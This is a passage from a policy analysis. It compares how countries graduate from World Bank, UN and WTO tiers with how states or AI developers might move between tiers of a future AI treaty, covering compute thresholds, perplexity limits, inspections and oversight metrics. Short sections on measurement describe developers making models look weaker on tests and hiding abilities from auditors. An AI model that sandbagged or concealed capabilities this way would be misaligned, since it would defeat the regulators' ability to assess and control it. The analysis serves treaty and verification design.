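China left IDA in 1999 but still borrows from the IBRD, and no rule requires it to stop. When a country's income passes the Graduation Discussion Income, the Bank considers whether the country can borrow from private markets on reasonable terms and whether its institutions are strong enough. China's income has been above that level for about a decade and now exceeds $13,000 per person, and its government can borrow abroad very cheaply.

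China's borrowing from the World Bank has shrunk through negotiation. In 2018 the IBRD's members agreed to increase its capital, and as part of the deal, the Bank would lend a larger share to poorer countries and charge richer ones more. New lending to China fell from about $2.4 billion in fiscal 2017 to $1.3 billion in fiscal 2019. That December the Bank adopted a plan to lend China between $1 billion and $1.5 billion a year until 2025, with the amount gradually falling. The United States objected that China should not be borrowing at all. By 2024 new lending was about $750 million, and in April 2025 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called it absurd to treat the world's second-largest economy as a developing country.

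Defenders of the loans reply that China pays interest at rates that cover the IBRD's costs, repays on time, and uses some of the money to reduce pollution that crosses its borders. This argument is stronger for IBRD loans than it would be for IDA loans, because part of the IBRD's profit goes to IDA. But the IBRD's capital limits how much it can lend, so a loan to China can still displace one to a poorer country. Without an exit rule, the outcome has depended on how hard other shareholders were willing to push for less lending to China. Their pressure has reduced it gradually, but there is still no agreement on when it will end.

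### Choosing one's own status at the WTO

WTO agreements give developing countries longer deadlines and lighter obligations, but they do not define "developing country". Each member decides for itself whether it is one, so it graduates only if it chooses to, although other members can challenge its use of a particular right. LDC status is different, because the WTO uses the UN's list.

In 2019 the United States proposed to end special treatment in future negotiations for any member that fell into one of four groups:

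- members of the OECD, or countries applying to join it
- members of the G20, a group of large economies
- countries that the World Bank classes as high-income
- countries with at least 0.5 per cent of world trade in goods

China, India and others opposed the proposal, which blocked it because the WTO makes such decisions by consensus. The United States had more success with individual countries. Brazil agreed in March 2019 to give up special treatment in future negotiations, in return for American support for its bid to join the OECD. South Korea made a similar commitment that October, after President Trump had threatened to stop treating some self-declared developing countries as such. In September 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, announced that China would not seek new special treatment in current or future negotiations.

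All three kept the rights they already had, because their promises apply only to new agreements, which the WTO rarely concludes. China also still calls itself a developing country. At the WTO's conference in March 2026, members could not agree even on several exemptions for LDCs, whose status nobody disputes. The concessions may still be useful precedents, because a member that gives up special treatment but keeps its status avoids a humiliating argument about what kind of country it is.

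An AI agreement could not easily let states choose their own tier, because too many would choose a lower tier with lighter duties and hardly any would choose one with tighter limits on training.

### Countries that returned to IDA

The World Bank uses the term "reverse graduation" for cases in which a former IDA borrower loses its creditworthiness for IBRD loans and becomes eligible for IDA again. By 2023, 13 countries had returned to IDA, 28 per cent of its graduates. The table shows some of these cases.

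| Country | Fiscal year of return | Bank's explanation | GNI per capita | IDA cutoff | Graduated again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 1989 | Lower oil prices | $370 | $580 | No |
| Egypt | 1991 | Gulf crisis, domestic policies, lower oil prices | $630 | $700 | 1999 |
| Philippines | 1991 | Devaluation, Gulf crisis | $645 | $700 | 1993 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 1992 | Recession | $730 | $740 | No |
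| Indonesia | 1999 | Asian financial crisis | $770 | $925 | 2008 |
| Papua New Guinea | 2003 | Trade shock, drought | $760 | $885 | No |
| Syria | 2017 | Civil war | $1,153 | $1,185 | No |
| Sri Lanka | 2023 | Economic collapse and default | $3,820 | $1,255 | No |

Nine of the 13 returned between fiscal 1989 and 1994. (The Bank describes this as over 70 per cent, though nine out of 13 is 69 per cent.) Many developing countries could not pay their debts in those years, and several of the nine depended on oil. The 28 per cent therefore reflects one bad period more than a steady risk that any graduate faces. Graduates today may be safer, partly because the Bank became more careful about letting countries leave, or they may not have faced a crisis on that scale yet.

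Before Sri Lanka, every country that returned to IDA met both of the ordinary tests. It had weak credit and, as far as the data show, an income below the cutoff. Devaluation helped push some of them below the cutoff, because the Bank measures income in dollars. When a country's currency falls, so does its measured income, even if people at home are producing as much as before. The credit problems were real, however. Nine of the 12 countries that returned before Sri Lanka had to renegotiate their foreign debts, and five of those later received large-scale debt relief.

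Only Egypt, Indonesia and the Philippines have graduated a second time. The Philippines was back in IDA for less than three years, Egypt for eight and Indonesia for almost ten. The other ten countries that returned were all still in IDA in fiscal 2024. Honduras and Nicaragua had been back for more than thirty years, so a country that returns in a crisis may stay long after the crisis is over.

The Bank can also help a country without changing its status. Over two decades IDA's donors approved exceptional temporary support for six middle-income countries. Iraq received it when war disrupted its oil industry, Jordan and Lebanon when they took in Syrian refugees, and Mongolia and Moldova during the pandemic. After Russia invaded Ukraine, both Ukraine and Moldova received it. Temporary support suits a short emergency better than reverse graduation because its end date is set from the start.

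### Sri Lanka and the framework that followed

Sri Lanka became a blend country in fiscal 2012 and left IDA in fiscal 2017. Growth was already slowing in 2019, before the pandemic cut off much of the country's income from tourism and from workers abroad. The government ran short of foreign currency for imports and debt payments, and in 2022 it defaulted on its international bonds. The Bank judged Sri Lanka no longer creditworthy.

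Sri Lanka's income was the obstacle to its return to IDA. At $3,820 per person, it was about three times the cutoff. A strict reading of the rules would have left the country too rich for IDA and too risky for the IBRD, just when it had lost access to private lenders. IDA's members instead compared it with the countries IDA actually served, most of which were also above the cutoff. The Bank expected Sri Lanka's income to fall below its level at graduation, to about the 75th percentile of incomes in IDA countries. Members endorsed the country's return in November 2022, and it took effect on 5 December.

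They also asked the Bank's management for a framework to guide future decisions. Under the one management proposed a year later, a country must first have lost all or most of its creditworthiness for IBRD loans and be unable to meet its needs from the market. The Bank then compares the country's income with the average for gap and blend countries, excluding small states. In fiscal 2024 that average was $2,226, almost exactly what the cutoff would have been if it had kept pace with world incomes since 1989.

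The Bank would also consider poverty and social conditions, exposure to shocks, the quality of public institutions, and the government's commitment to reform. Meeting the two main tests would start a review but not guarantee a return. The framework is meant for deep crises from which a country is unlikely to recover soon, and it covers every IBRD borrower, including those that have never been in IDA.

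Sri Lanka's case led to the framework, but its income would have been well above the framework's guide of $2,226. The Bank could still have admitted Sri Lanka, because the guide is not a limit and officials may also consider where income is heading. A finance minister in a similar position would therefore learn little from the guide about whether the Bank would admit their country.

The guide also depends on which countries are still in IDA. If ten gap and blend countries have an average income of $2,226 and one with an income of $5,000 graduates, the average for the other nine falls to about $1,918. A stricter graduation policy would therefore make it harder for former borrowers to come back, unless the Bank made more exceptions.

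Each of these countries stood to gain cheaper loans by returning. In an AI agreement where graduation lifts restrictions, returning to the lower tier would bring the restrictions back. No government would volunteer for that, so inspectors or other states would have to start the process. IDA's experience is useful for judging whether a country has deteriorated, but it includes no country that was sent back against its will.

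### The way back to LDC status and trade preferences

No graduate has rejoined the LDC list. The CDP has no special procedure for readmitting graduates, so a country that wanted to return would have to meet all three entry criteria again. The entry rules have also excluded countries with more than 75 million people. Bangladesh has more than twice that many, so once it leaves it could not return however poor it became.

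If Angola had left the least-developed-country list in 2021 as planned, it would have been off the list when its average income fell to $2,027. That is still nearly twice the limit for entry, so Angola could not have rejoined with the same figures that now entitle it to stay. Governments therefore have a sound reason to ask for delay, since they can't easily undo a mistaken exit. An easier way back might reduce the demand for extensions, though IDA has one and its borrowers still tend to stay for a long time.

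GSP preferences are easier to recover, at least in principle. The EU and the US both have rules for restoring preferences on particular products. The EU's income test also uses the World Bank's current classification, so a country that drops back to lower-middle-income should be able to qualify again. However, its exporters' former customers may have signed contracts elsewhere, and Congress would have to renew the American scheme before any country could return to it.

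## How do AI rules sort states and developers today, and how does one change tier?

No AI treaty that sorts states into tiers is in force as of December 2026, and none appears to be under negotiation. The closest equivalent for states was a January 2025 US export rule, which put countries into three groups and lasted four months. For developers, laws in Europe and New York already attach heavier duties to some models and companies than to others.

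### International agreements without tiers

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding international agreement on AI for signature in September 2024. The agreement needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council members, according to Wahl in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, but in June the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still gave no date for it to take effect for the EU. The agreement's duties are the same for every party, though each government may choose how to apply them to private companies.

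ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, decided in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. But their summit produced no binding AI agreement, according to Mills's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026).

Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to win support for a "Manchester Compact". It would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The same principles would apply to all countries, so there would be no lower tier to leave. ENIKOS's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relaying a Politico report, expects American reservations and a tight timetable to make agreement very difficult.

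### Three groups of countries for American chips

The US Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Framework a week before President Biden left office. It sorted countries into three groups and limited how many advanced AI chips each country could buy. The top group, the United States and 18 allies including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips with few restrictions. The bottom group, mainly countries under American arms embargoes such as China, Russia and Iran, could expect the department to refuse nearly all sales. Every other country was in the middle group.

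The rule counted processing power rather than chips, using a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. A middle-group country could import 790 million points between 2025 and 2027. Nvidia's H100, then the standard AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the limit was roughly 50,000 H100s. There were several ways to get more:

- Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s did not count towards the limit.
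- A government that aligned its export controls and technology security with American policy could double its country's limit to about 100,000.
- A company that met American security standards could apply for a separate allowance of up to about 320,000 over two years.
- An approved cloud company from the top group could place up to 7 per cent of its worldwide AI computing power in any one middle-group country.

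None of these moved a country into the top group, and the rule included no test that a country could pass to join it. Ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top group. Poland and Portugal were in the middle group, though they belong to the same single market, and neither government could look up what it would have to change. Companies had a better route, since they could earn their allowance by securing their data centres against theft.

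The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, two days before companies had to start complying. It said the framework would burden American firms and had damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Older licensing rules for China and some other countries remained in force.

The administration promised a replacement but then relied mostly on individual deals. In November 2025 it allowed one company in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips each, if they met security and reporting requirements. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, which had been in the framework's bottom group, if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue.

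A middle-group government probably preferred this, because a good negotiator could now get more than the old limit. But it could no longer work out from a published rule what it was entitled to. The new arrangement resembles the American GSP, where a president's discretion over India and Turkey mattered more than the income test. The change also shows how vulnerable a tier system is when one government both sets the tiers and controls the supply.

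### Models that cross the European threshold

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts models instead of countries. Developers of general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk" must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will.

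The Commission can also place a model in the class even if it falls below the threshold, provided its abilities or reach are equivalent. It considers the model's size, benchmark results and number of users, among other things. One of the Act's markers of reach is 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

When a developer notifies the Commission of a model, it can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used. If the Commission disagrees, the model stays in the systemic-risk class. If the Commission designated the model on its own initiative, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, provided it has new and detailed reasons. If the Commission refuses, the developer has to wait another six months to ask again.

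Unlike a country's income, which can fall back below IDA's cutoff, the computing already used to train a model never decreases. An old model could therefore stay in the class long after better ones have made it unremarkable, unless the Commission accepts an argument for removing it or changes the threshold. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware, and the European Parliament and the member governments can object.

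A developer whose model enters the class loses the benefit of lighter duties, so it has a reason to stop training just short of 10^25 operations. The Commission can designate smaller models too, which makes stopping short less useful. IDA has no similar power to treat a country with an income of $1,360 per person as though it had crossed a cutoff of $1,365.

### Revenue as a threshold in New York

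New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adds a test of company size. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. These developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 used a threshold of $100 million in computing spending instead, but the governor negotiated changes that brought the law close to California's.

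A company can move up or down a tier as its revenue changes. A developer that earned $520 million in 2027 and $480 million in 2028 would have the full duties in 2028 but not in 2029, even if its models were just as dangerous. Unlike IDA and the EU's GSP, the law has no waiting period.

The revenue test is a reasonable way to spare small firms the cost of compliance, but it would work badly in a treaty. A state laboratory that sells nothing has no revenue, however powerful its models are. National income would be no better, since a small rich country may have no AI industry while a larger, poorer one trains advanced models.

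### Proposals for agreements that treat states differently

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed the clearest procedure for changing tier in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). A new international organisation would certify states whose AI regulation met common standards. Certified states could ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified states and refuse to sell them specialised chips. An uncertified state would leave the lower tier by bringing its regulation up to the standard. Trager and colleagues took part of the idea from the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering and removes them after they carry out an agreed plan and inspectors visit.

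Certification would let a state exit restrictions if its safeguards were good enough. An international organisation would judge the safeguards, so a rival government could not simply veto the result.

Other proposals focus more on who should join an agreement than on how a country's treatment would change over time. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe suggested a coalition whose members would regulate advanced AI, share its benefits widely and keep non-members from undermining those rules. A state would change tier mainly by accepting the commitments and joining. The essay sets no income or capability level at which a country would stop receiving shared benefits.

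*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Claire Dennis and colleagues, examines how richer states or companies could share computing power, access to AI systems, or some of the money that AI earns. Sharing computing power would give recipients more independence, but it could also help them build dangerous systems. The paper doesn't propose a rule for graduating recipients. Any scheme that followed it would eventually face the same problem as IDA, where some countries could pay for themselves but would rather not.

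The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that fears human extinction from AI, avoided tiers among members. Its draft treaty of November 2025 would bar every member from training a model with more than 10^24 operations. No state could graduate from that limit, though members could revise it for everyone. This removes the complaint about unequal treatment, but the United States and China would have to give up training runs they already do.

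OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed in November 2026 that AI developers agree on a series of capability limits and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal therefore includes a condition for passing each limit but nobody to decide whether a company has met it.

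### The fixed classes of the nuclear treaty

Under the cut-off date in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, China counts as a nuclear-weapon state because it first tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, but its rival India, which first tested one in 1974, does not. India could join the treaty only by giving up its weapons, and it has never joined.

In a 1998 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, called this arrangement "nuclear apartheid". He objected that five states kept nuclear weapons for their own security while telling the rest of the world that it did not need them. The treaty obliges its members to negotiate towards disarmament, which would end the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, but it sets no deadline. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, which in Singh's view made the five arsenals permanently legitimate.

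The word "apartheid" is an exaggeration, because states joined the treaty voluntarily and many of them are safer for it. Singh was right that the classes depend on history and leave no way to graduate, but there is a strong reason for that. If a state could join the upper class by exploding a bomb, the treaty would reward the proliferation it exists to prevent.

India later got some of the benefits without the status. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that control most nuclear exports, exempted India from its ban on trade with states that don't accept inspections of all their nuclear sites. India kept its weapons and remained outside the treaty. The rules had no route to better treatment, but India was powerful enough to get it through diplomacy. Pakistan asked for a similar exemption and didn't get one.

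An AI treaty that gave more freedom to states with the most advanced models would have the same problem, since governments would hurry to build such models while they could still qualify. Granting that freedom based on a test of safeguards would reward something other members want. The treaty would still have to measure capability as well, to decide which duties a state needs.

### Counting chips and training compute

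Chips are the easiest thing to count, because they are physical objects and few companies make them. But inspectors can't judge a country's computing power from the count unless they also know which chips it has. The American limit of 790 million performance points allowed 50,000 H100s but only about 22,000 of Nvidia's later B200s, which score about 36,000 each. Inspectors also can't tell from a count whether a country uses its chips to train models or to run a hospital booking system.

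Training compute, the number of operations used to build a model, is closer to what matters, but it has become a much weaker guide to capability. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier forward, used less than 10^26 operations. Much of the recent progress has come from better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same computing power.

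Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 operations exposes a weakness in laws that use that number to define a frontier model, as New York's does. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on this threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The advice does not look self-serving, because McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, since he believes it trains its models more efficiently.

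A lower compute threshold would have to be lowered again as training became more efficient. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, a model that needed 10^26 operations today would need an eighth as many in three years, just above 10^25. A fixed compute threshold therefore becomes too lenient over time, unlike IDA's fixed cutoff, which became too strict as the world grew richer.

The consequences for a treaty could be serious, because small training runs are easier to hide. LessWrong user backslashN argued in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Anthropic's figures were bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters of chips. Vladimir Nesov, another user, replied that this depended on how much computing the most dangerous abilities require, and guessed that Anthropic's strongest models had used more than 10^26. Anthropic's statement covers only most of its 2026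 models, so Nesov may be right about the strongest.

### Measuring what a model can do

A treaty could instead test models directly, but a test stops distinguishing between models as their scores approach the maximum. Understanding AI, a newsletter, gives the example of MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. The best score rose from 43.9 per cent in 2020 to 86.4 per cent by 2023 and 90.2 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 per cent. A tier boundary at 85 per cent would have separated the leaders from everyone else in 2023, but almost nobody would have fallen below it a few years later.

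Combining many tests into an index delays this problem, and the research group Epoch AI publishes one that allows comparisons over several years. But an index can rank models more reliably than it can show how far apart they are, and a small gain may include one dangerous new ability. METR, which evaluates advanced models, has found that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

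OpenAI favours a measure that does not depend on exam questions. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Text is divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p* is the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, then:

loss = the average of −ln(*p*), and perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. If the probability were one half, the perplexity would be 2, so lower is better.

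In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues for measuring AI models by their error in predicting text. The argument is that modern AI techniques mostly draw on an intelligence that comes from training models to predict text, so better prediction is the best sign of new abilities, including ones nobody has thought to test for. The measure also works however much of the research AI does itself. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has kept tracking progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. Unlike a compute threshold, prediction error also falls when algorithms improve.

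Its main weakness is that it covers only pretraining, the first stage of building a model. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to teach it to reason and write code. The figures in the table cover four OpenAI models and come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a report on Kaplan's article.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
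|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that such a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make progress. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining and proposes using it alongside other measurements.

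Kaplan's other objection is that developers can change a model's perplexity by adjusting how they train or evaluate it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity on such text is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. To catch those, they would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out abilities the developer had hidden.

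Even honestly reported perplexity figures can mislead. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token and would make them appear closer to a common limit, according to Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve this problem with a shared set of test texts. They support a perplexity limit despite its faults because they think an imperfect standard could be improved once companies had adopted it.

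They worry more about what happens when a limit is lifted. Developers held at a fixed perplexity would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, and could then improve very quickly once the limit was gone. A state that graduated from a cap on training might make the same sudden jump. This cliff effect would run in the opposite direction from the one countries experience when they graduate from aid.

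### Measuring the capacity to oversee AI

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how well people can watch and interrupt a company's AI agents, how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and check the figures. Altman and Brockman also want the first capability limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

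These measures describe companies, and a treaty would need equivalents for governments. Inspectors could check whether a regulator has the legal power to stop a training run, how many qualified staff it employs, and how quickly it learned of past incidents. None of these checks produces a single number like GNI per capita. Incident reports are especially hard to interpret, because a country with a good reporting system will record more incidents than one that doesn't monitor for them.

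A developer trying to stay under a limit on a capability test can easily make its model look weaker, since any model can be made to predict text badly. A government trying to escape a restriction has to make its oversight look stronger, and could do so by passing a law it never enforces or training its staff for the week of the inspection. An unannounced exercise, in which inspectors ask the regulator to find and halt a test run, would be harder to fake than a written checklist.

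## What would a fair and workable exit from an AI treaty tier need?

Before negotiators can design an exit process, they have to decide what a state must prove to leave its tier. They could test how powerful the state's AI models are, how well its government controls them, or whether it can pay for its own computing. A state can pass one of these tests and fail another. This could happen to a rich state with powerful models and hardly any regulation, or to a poorer one with a competent regulator and no large models.

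Older security treaties offer little help. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most only set out how a dissatisfied state can withdraw.

The development regimes publish exit tests, but every country that graduated was losing benefits. Direct evidence shows that governments delay such exits, and weaker evidence suggests that some aid-dependent governments understate their income. None of these countries was trying to escape a restriction. We can only predict, by reversing the incentive, that such a country would overstate its safeguards or rush to qualify, and that countries already free of the restriction would make the test stricter.

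### Which test should open which door

A state's duties should depend on its AI capability. Stauffacher (2026) argues in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace, that safety rules should depend on what AI systems can do, regardless of who built them. American, Chinese and European models would then face the same obligations, which Stauffacher thinks would make the rules easier for rivals to accept.

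Greater capability should not lift restrictions, because governments would then race to build stronger models. A test of safe conduct avoids this. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" whose members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that an international agency had found to comply with its safeguards. A state that failed could ask for another assessment once it complied. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, also propose a certification scheme that judges a state by how it regulates AI.

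Support needs a third test. If subsidised computing ended when a state passed its safeguards inspection, a government that valued the subsidy would have a reason to keep its regulator weak. IDA has this problem because a country it finds creditworthy moves closer to graduation.

| Test | What it should change | Danger if it changed something else | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of a state's models | Adds duties | States race to build stronger models to escape limits | Stauffacher |
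| Quality of safeguards | Lifts limits on chips and training | States keep regulators weak to retain support | Belfield, Trager and colleagues |
| Ability to pay | Ends subsidies | Rich states escape limits without good safeguards | Inference from IDA |

Even the third test depends on why other states provide the support. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* distinguishes between economic growth, technological self-determination and geopolitical aims. A higher income is a sensible reason to stop support that is meant to promote growth, but if the support is meant to keep a state in the agreement, stopping it when the state gets richer could drive the state out.

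### One measure or several

The LDC rule lets a country leave after passing two of three tests. This rule suits an exit from benefits, because if a country had to pass all three, its government could keep the benefits by neglecting one.

The same rule would be dangerous for lifting a cap on training. A state with good laws and qualified inspectors but poor computer security could pass, and thieves could then copy its strongest model. The state should have to pass every essential safeguards test, with no averaging across tests. Mozambique's human assets score shows how an average can hide a serious failure. Choosing the essential safeguards is a matter of judgement. *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a forum post about a treaty proposal, lists audits of models, information security and governance practices, which is a reasonable start.

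A longer list of exit conditions is not necessarily better. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries in tiers using many published conditions. For international participation, it considers whether a country has hosted an AI governance conference or summit since 2024. That is useful information about diplomacy, but a government can host a summit without being able to stop a training run. If hosting one helped to lift a restriction, governments would host more summits to qualify.

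Inspectors could use AI incidents as evidence without setting a maximum number for applicants to stay under. The UN Committee for Development Policy already consults extra indicators that have no thresholds, to find weaknesses that its three criteria miss. A maximum would give the applicant a reason not to report incidents, and Finke warns that someone who wanted the limits to stay could cause incidents deliberately.

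Finke would put accuracy ahead of ease of verification when choosing conditions for relaxing limits, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Ease of verification probably deserves more weight than Finke gives it when individual states move between tiers, because a state can exploit any vagueness in the test to keep a rival out.

### A fixed or an indexed threshold

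The evidence is strong against leaving an income cutoff unadjusted. IDA's cutoff fell behind world incomes, and the World Bank ended up making exceptions. Tying the cutoff for AI subsidies to world income by a published formula would avoid this, although governments near the cutoff would still have a reason to understate their income.

A threshold based on training compute would go out of date faster. Stauffacher suggests binding rules for models that use roughly 10^26 to 10^27 operations and also show abilities well beyond the previous state of the art. The UN's scientific panel on AI would review the threshold on a fixed schedule, which is a good idea because a fixed amount of compute becomes a weaker guide to capability as algorithms improve. But a rule that required both conditions could miss a highly capable model trained with less compute. Capability alone should trigger the duties,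 and compute should serve as an early warning.

The safeguards standard will also have to rise, because stronger models need better protection. This gives upper-tier states their best opportunity to exclude a rival, since they can cite a new danger and raise the standard just before the rival meets it. A treaty could guard against this by applying every increase to the upper tier on the same day and giving any state already under assessment a fixed period to catch up. Governments that had to pass the test themselves would be less likely to make it impossible. This is an inference from the WTO's objection to closed lists, and it has much less evidence than the case for indexing.

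### One reading or two

Zambia and Angola both met the criteria for leaving LDC status and then fell back. These are only two cases, but they show that a country can pass one assessment without making lasting progress. A second assessment guards against withdrawing a country's benefits because of a temporary boom. When a state is seeking release from AI treaty restrictions, the second inspection should be unannounced, because its regulator may have performed well the first time only because it knew inspectors were coming. This inspection could follow within months.

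Restoring a restriction should not require a second reading. If inspectors find that a regulator has lost control of a dangerous model, waiting for one would leave other states exposed.

### Who assesses, who decides and who must ask

*New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a treaty in which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could also pause development. Combining the two powers makes sense in an emergency. Promotion to a higher tier is less urgent and more political, so the LDC system, in which experts assess and governments decide, is a better model, provided the governments can't put off the decision indefinitely.

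The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), shows how much power the founders could keep. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, which could later expand to include other states with significant power or leverage over AI. These are the states that could make an agreement work, but choosing members this way rewards power.

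Trager and colleagues would give seats to states with and without advanced AI industries, technical experts and civil society. They accept that powerful states may refuse to join without extra influence. They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency as one precedent, because its outgoing board gives seats to the ten countries it considers most advanced in atomic technology. A possible compromise would guarantee the leading AI states seats when the board sets standards, but give them no veto over another state's application.

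What happens when the deciding body doesn't act matters as much as who sits on it. Kiribati and Tuvalu remain LDCs because they can't graduate until the Economic and Social Council acts. There are few such cases, but the mechanism is clear. In an AI agreement, a state that passed its inspections could move up after 60 days unless a large majority voted against it and published safety reasons for doing so. The same default would work for exit from benefits, where a state's friends, rather than its rivals, obstruct the change. It would also let a state move up because of a mistaken inspection, so the first rights a state gains should be modest.

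If a government stands to lose benefits by leaving a tier, assessors should examine it on a fixed schedule. IDA's gap countries control the date of their own assessment, and a treaty should not allow this. A state seeking release from restrictions could apply whenever it was ready, with a six-month wait after a failure like the one in the EU's AI Act. Inspectors would need the power to reimpose the restrictions without the state's consent.

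### Phasing, delay and a way back

Trade studies show that losing a preference suddenly does harm, but nobody has shown that phasing the preference out prevents it. Reducing an AI subsidy over several years is therefore a sensible precaution, though little evidence supports it.

Lifting restrictions in steps is safer than lifting them all at once. Finke envisages a series of increases in the permitted training compute, each after a condition is met. Conditions are better than dates because, as Finke points out, developers who know when a limit will expire can use the time before then to prepare a burst of development.

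The General Assembly's repeated extensions are good evidence that a body with no firm limits will grant delays generously. A treaty could therefore allow a state losing benefits a single one-year extension for a shock it didn't cause. When a state is leaving restrictions behind, requests for delay would come from its competitors. They should have to name a specific weakness in the state's safeguards, which inspectors would check within 90 days. General worries about AI belong in the review of the standard, where the outcome applies to every state.

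Being able to return to a tier might make governments less afraid to give up its benefits, though IDA's experience gives little support for this. Where a tier imposes restrictions, being able to return a state to it protects other states. Belfield argues that advanced chips go out of date within months or years, so exporters can weaken a state's position by refusing to sell it new ones. This would work slowly, because the state would still have its old chips and models.

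The UN Committee for Development Policy monitors a country for seven to nine years after it graduates, annually at first and then at two triennial reviews. An AI agency would need to monitor graduates for at least as long and would need powers the committee lacks.

### What outsiders attach to the label

Companies and governments would probably rely on AI tiers the way aid donors rely on IDA's income line. The evidence that donors respond to the line is fairly strong, although researchers disagree about how much.

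Trager and colleagues would build this response into the agreement. A state could be certified only if its own laws restricted trade in AI products and chips with uncertified states. Governments would then need to make an effort to avoid enforcing the rules, rather than find the political will to enforce them. This would make certification valuable, but a wrong decision about one state would affect its trade with every certified state.

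Inspectors could limit the damage by publishing a dated result for each safeguard along with the tier. A chip exporter could then rely on the result for physical security without assuming that the state's regulator was also competent. When a state is due to lose benefits, providers could agree to end their support in different years so that it doesn't lose everything at once. Both ideas are inferences from how donors treat IDA's line.

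### One country under two timetables

Suppose an invented country, Tarvia, is in the lower tier of an AI treaty. It may not use more than 10^25 operations to train a model, and it receives subsidised computing time. Its new regulator is good enough to pass an inspection in early 2027.

Under a rule like the one for LDCs, nothing would change until Tarvia passed again in 2030. Governments would then approve its exit and give it three to five years to prepare. It would leave the tier between 2033 and 2035, six to eight years after it first passed.

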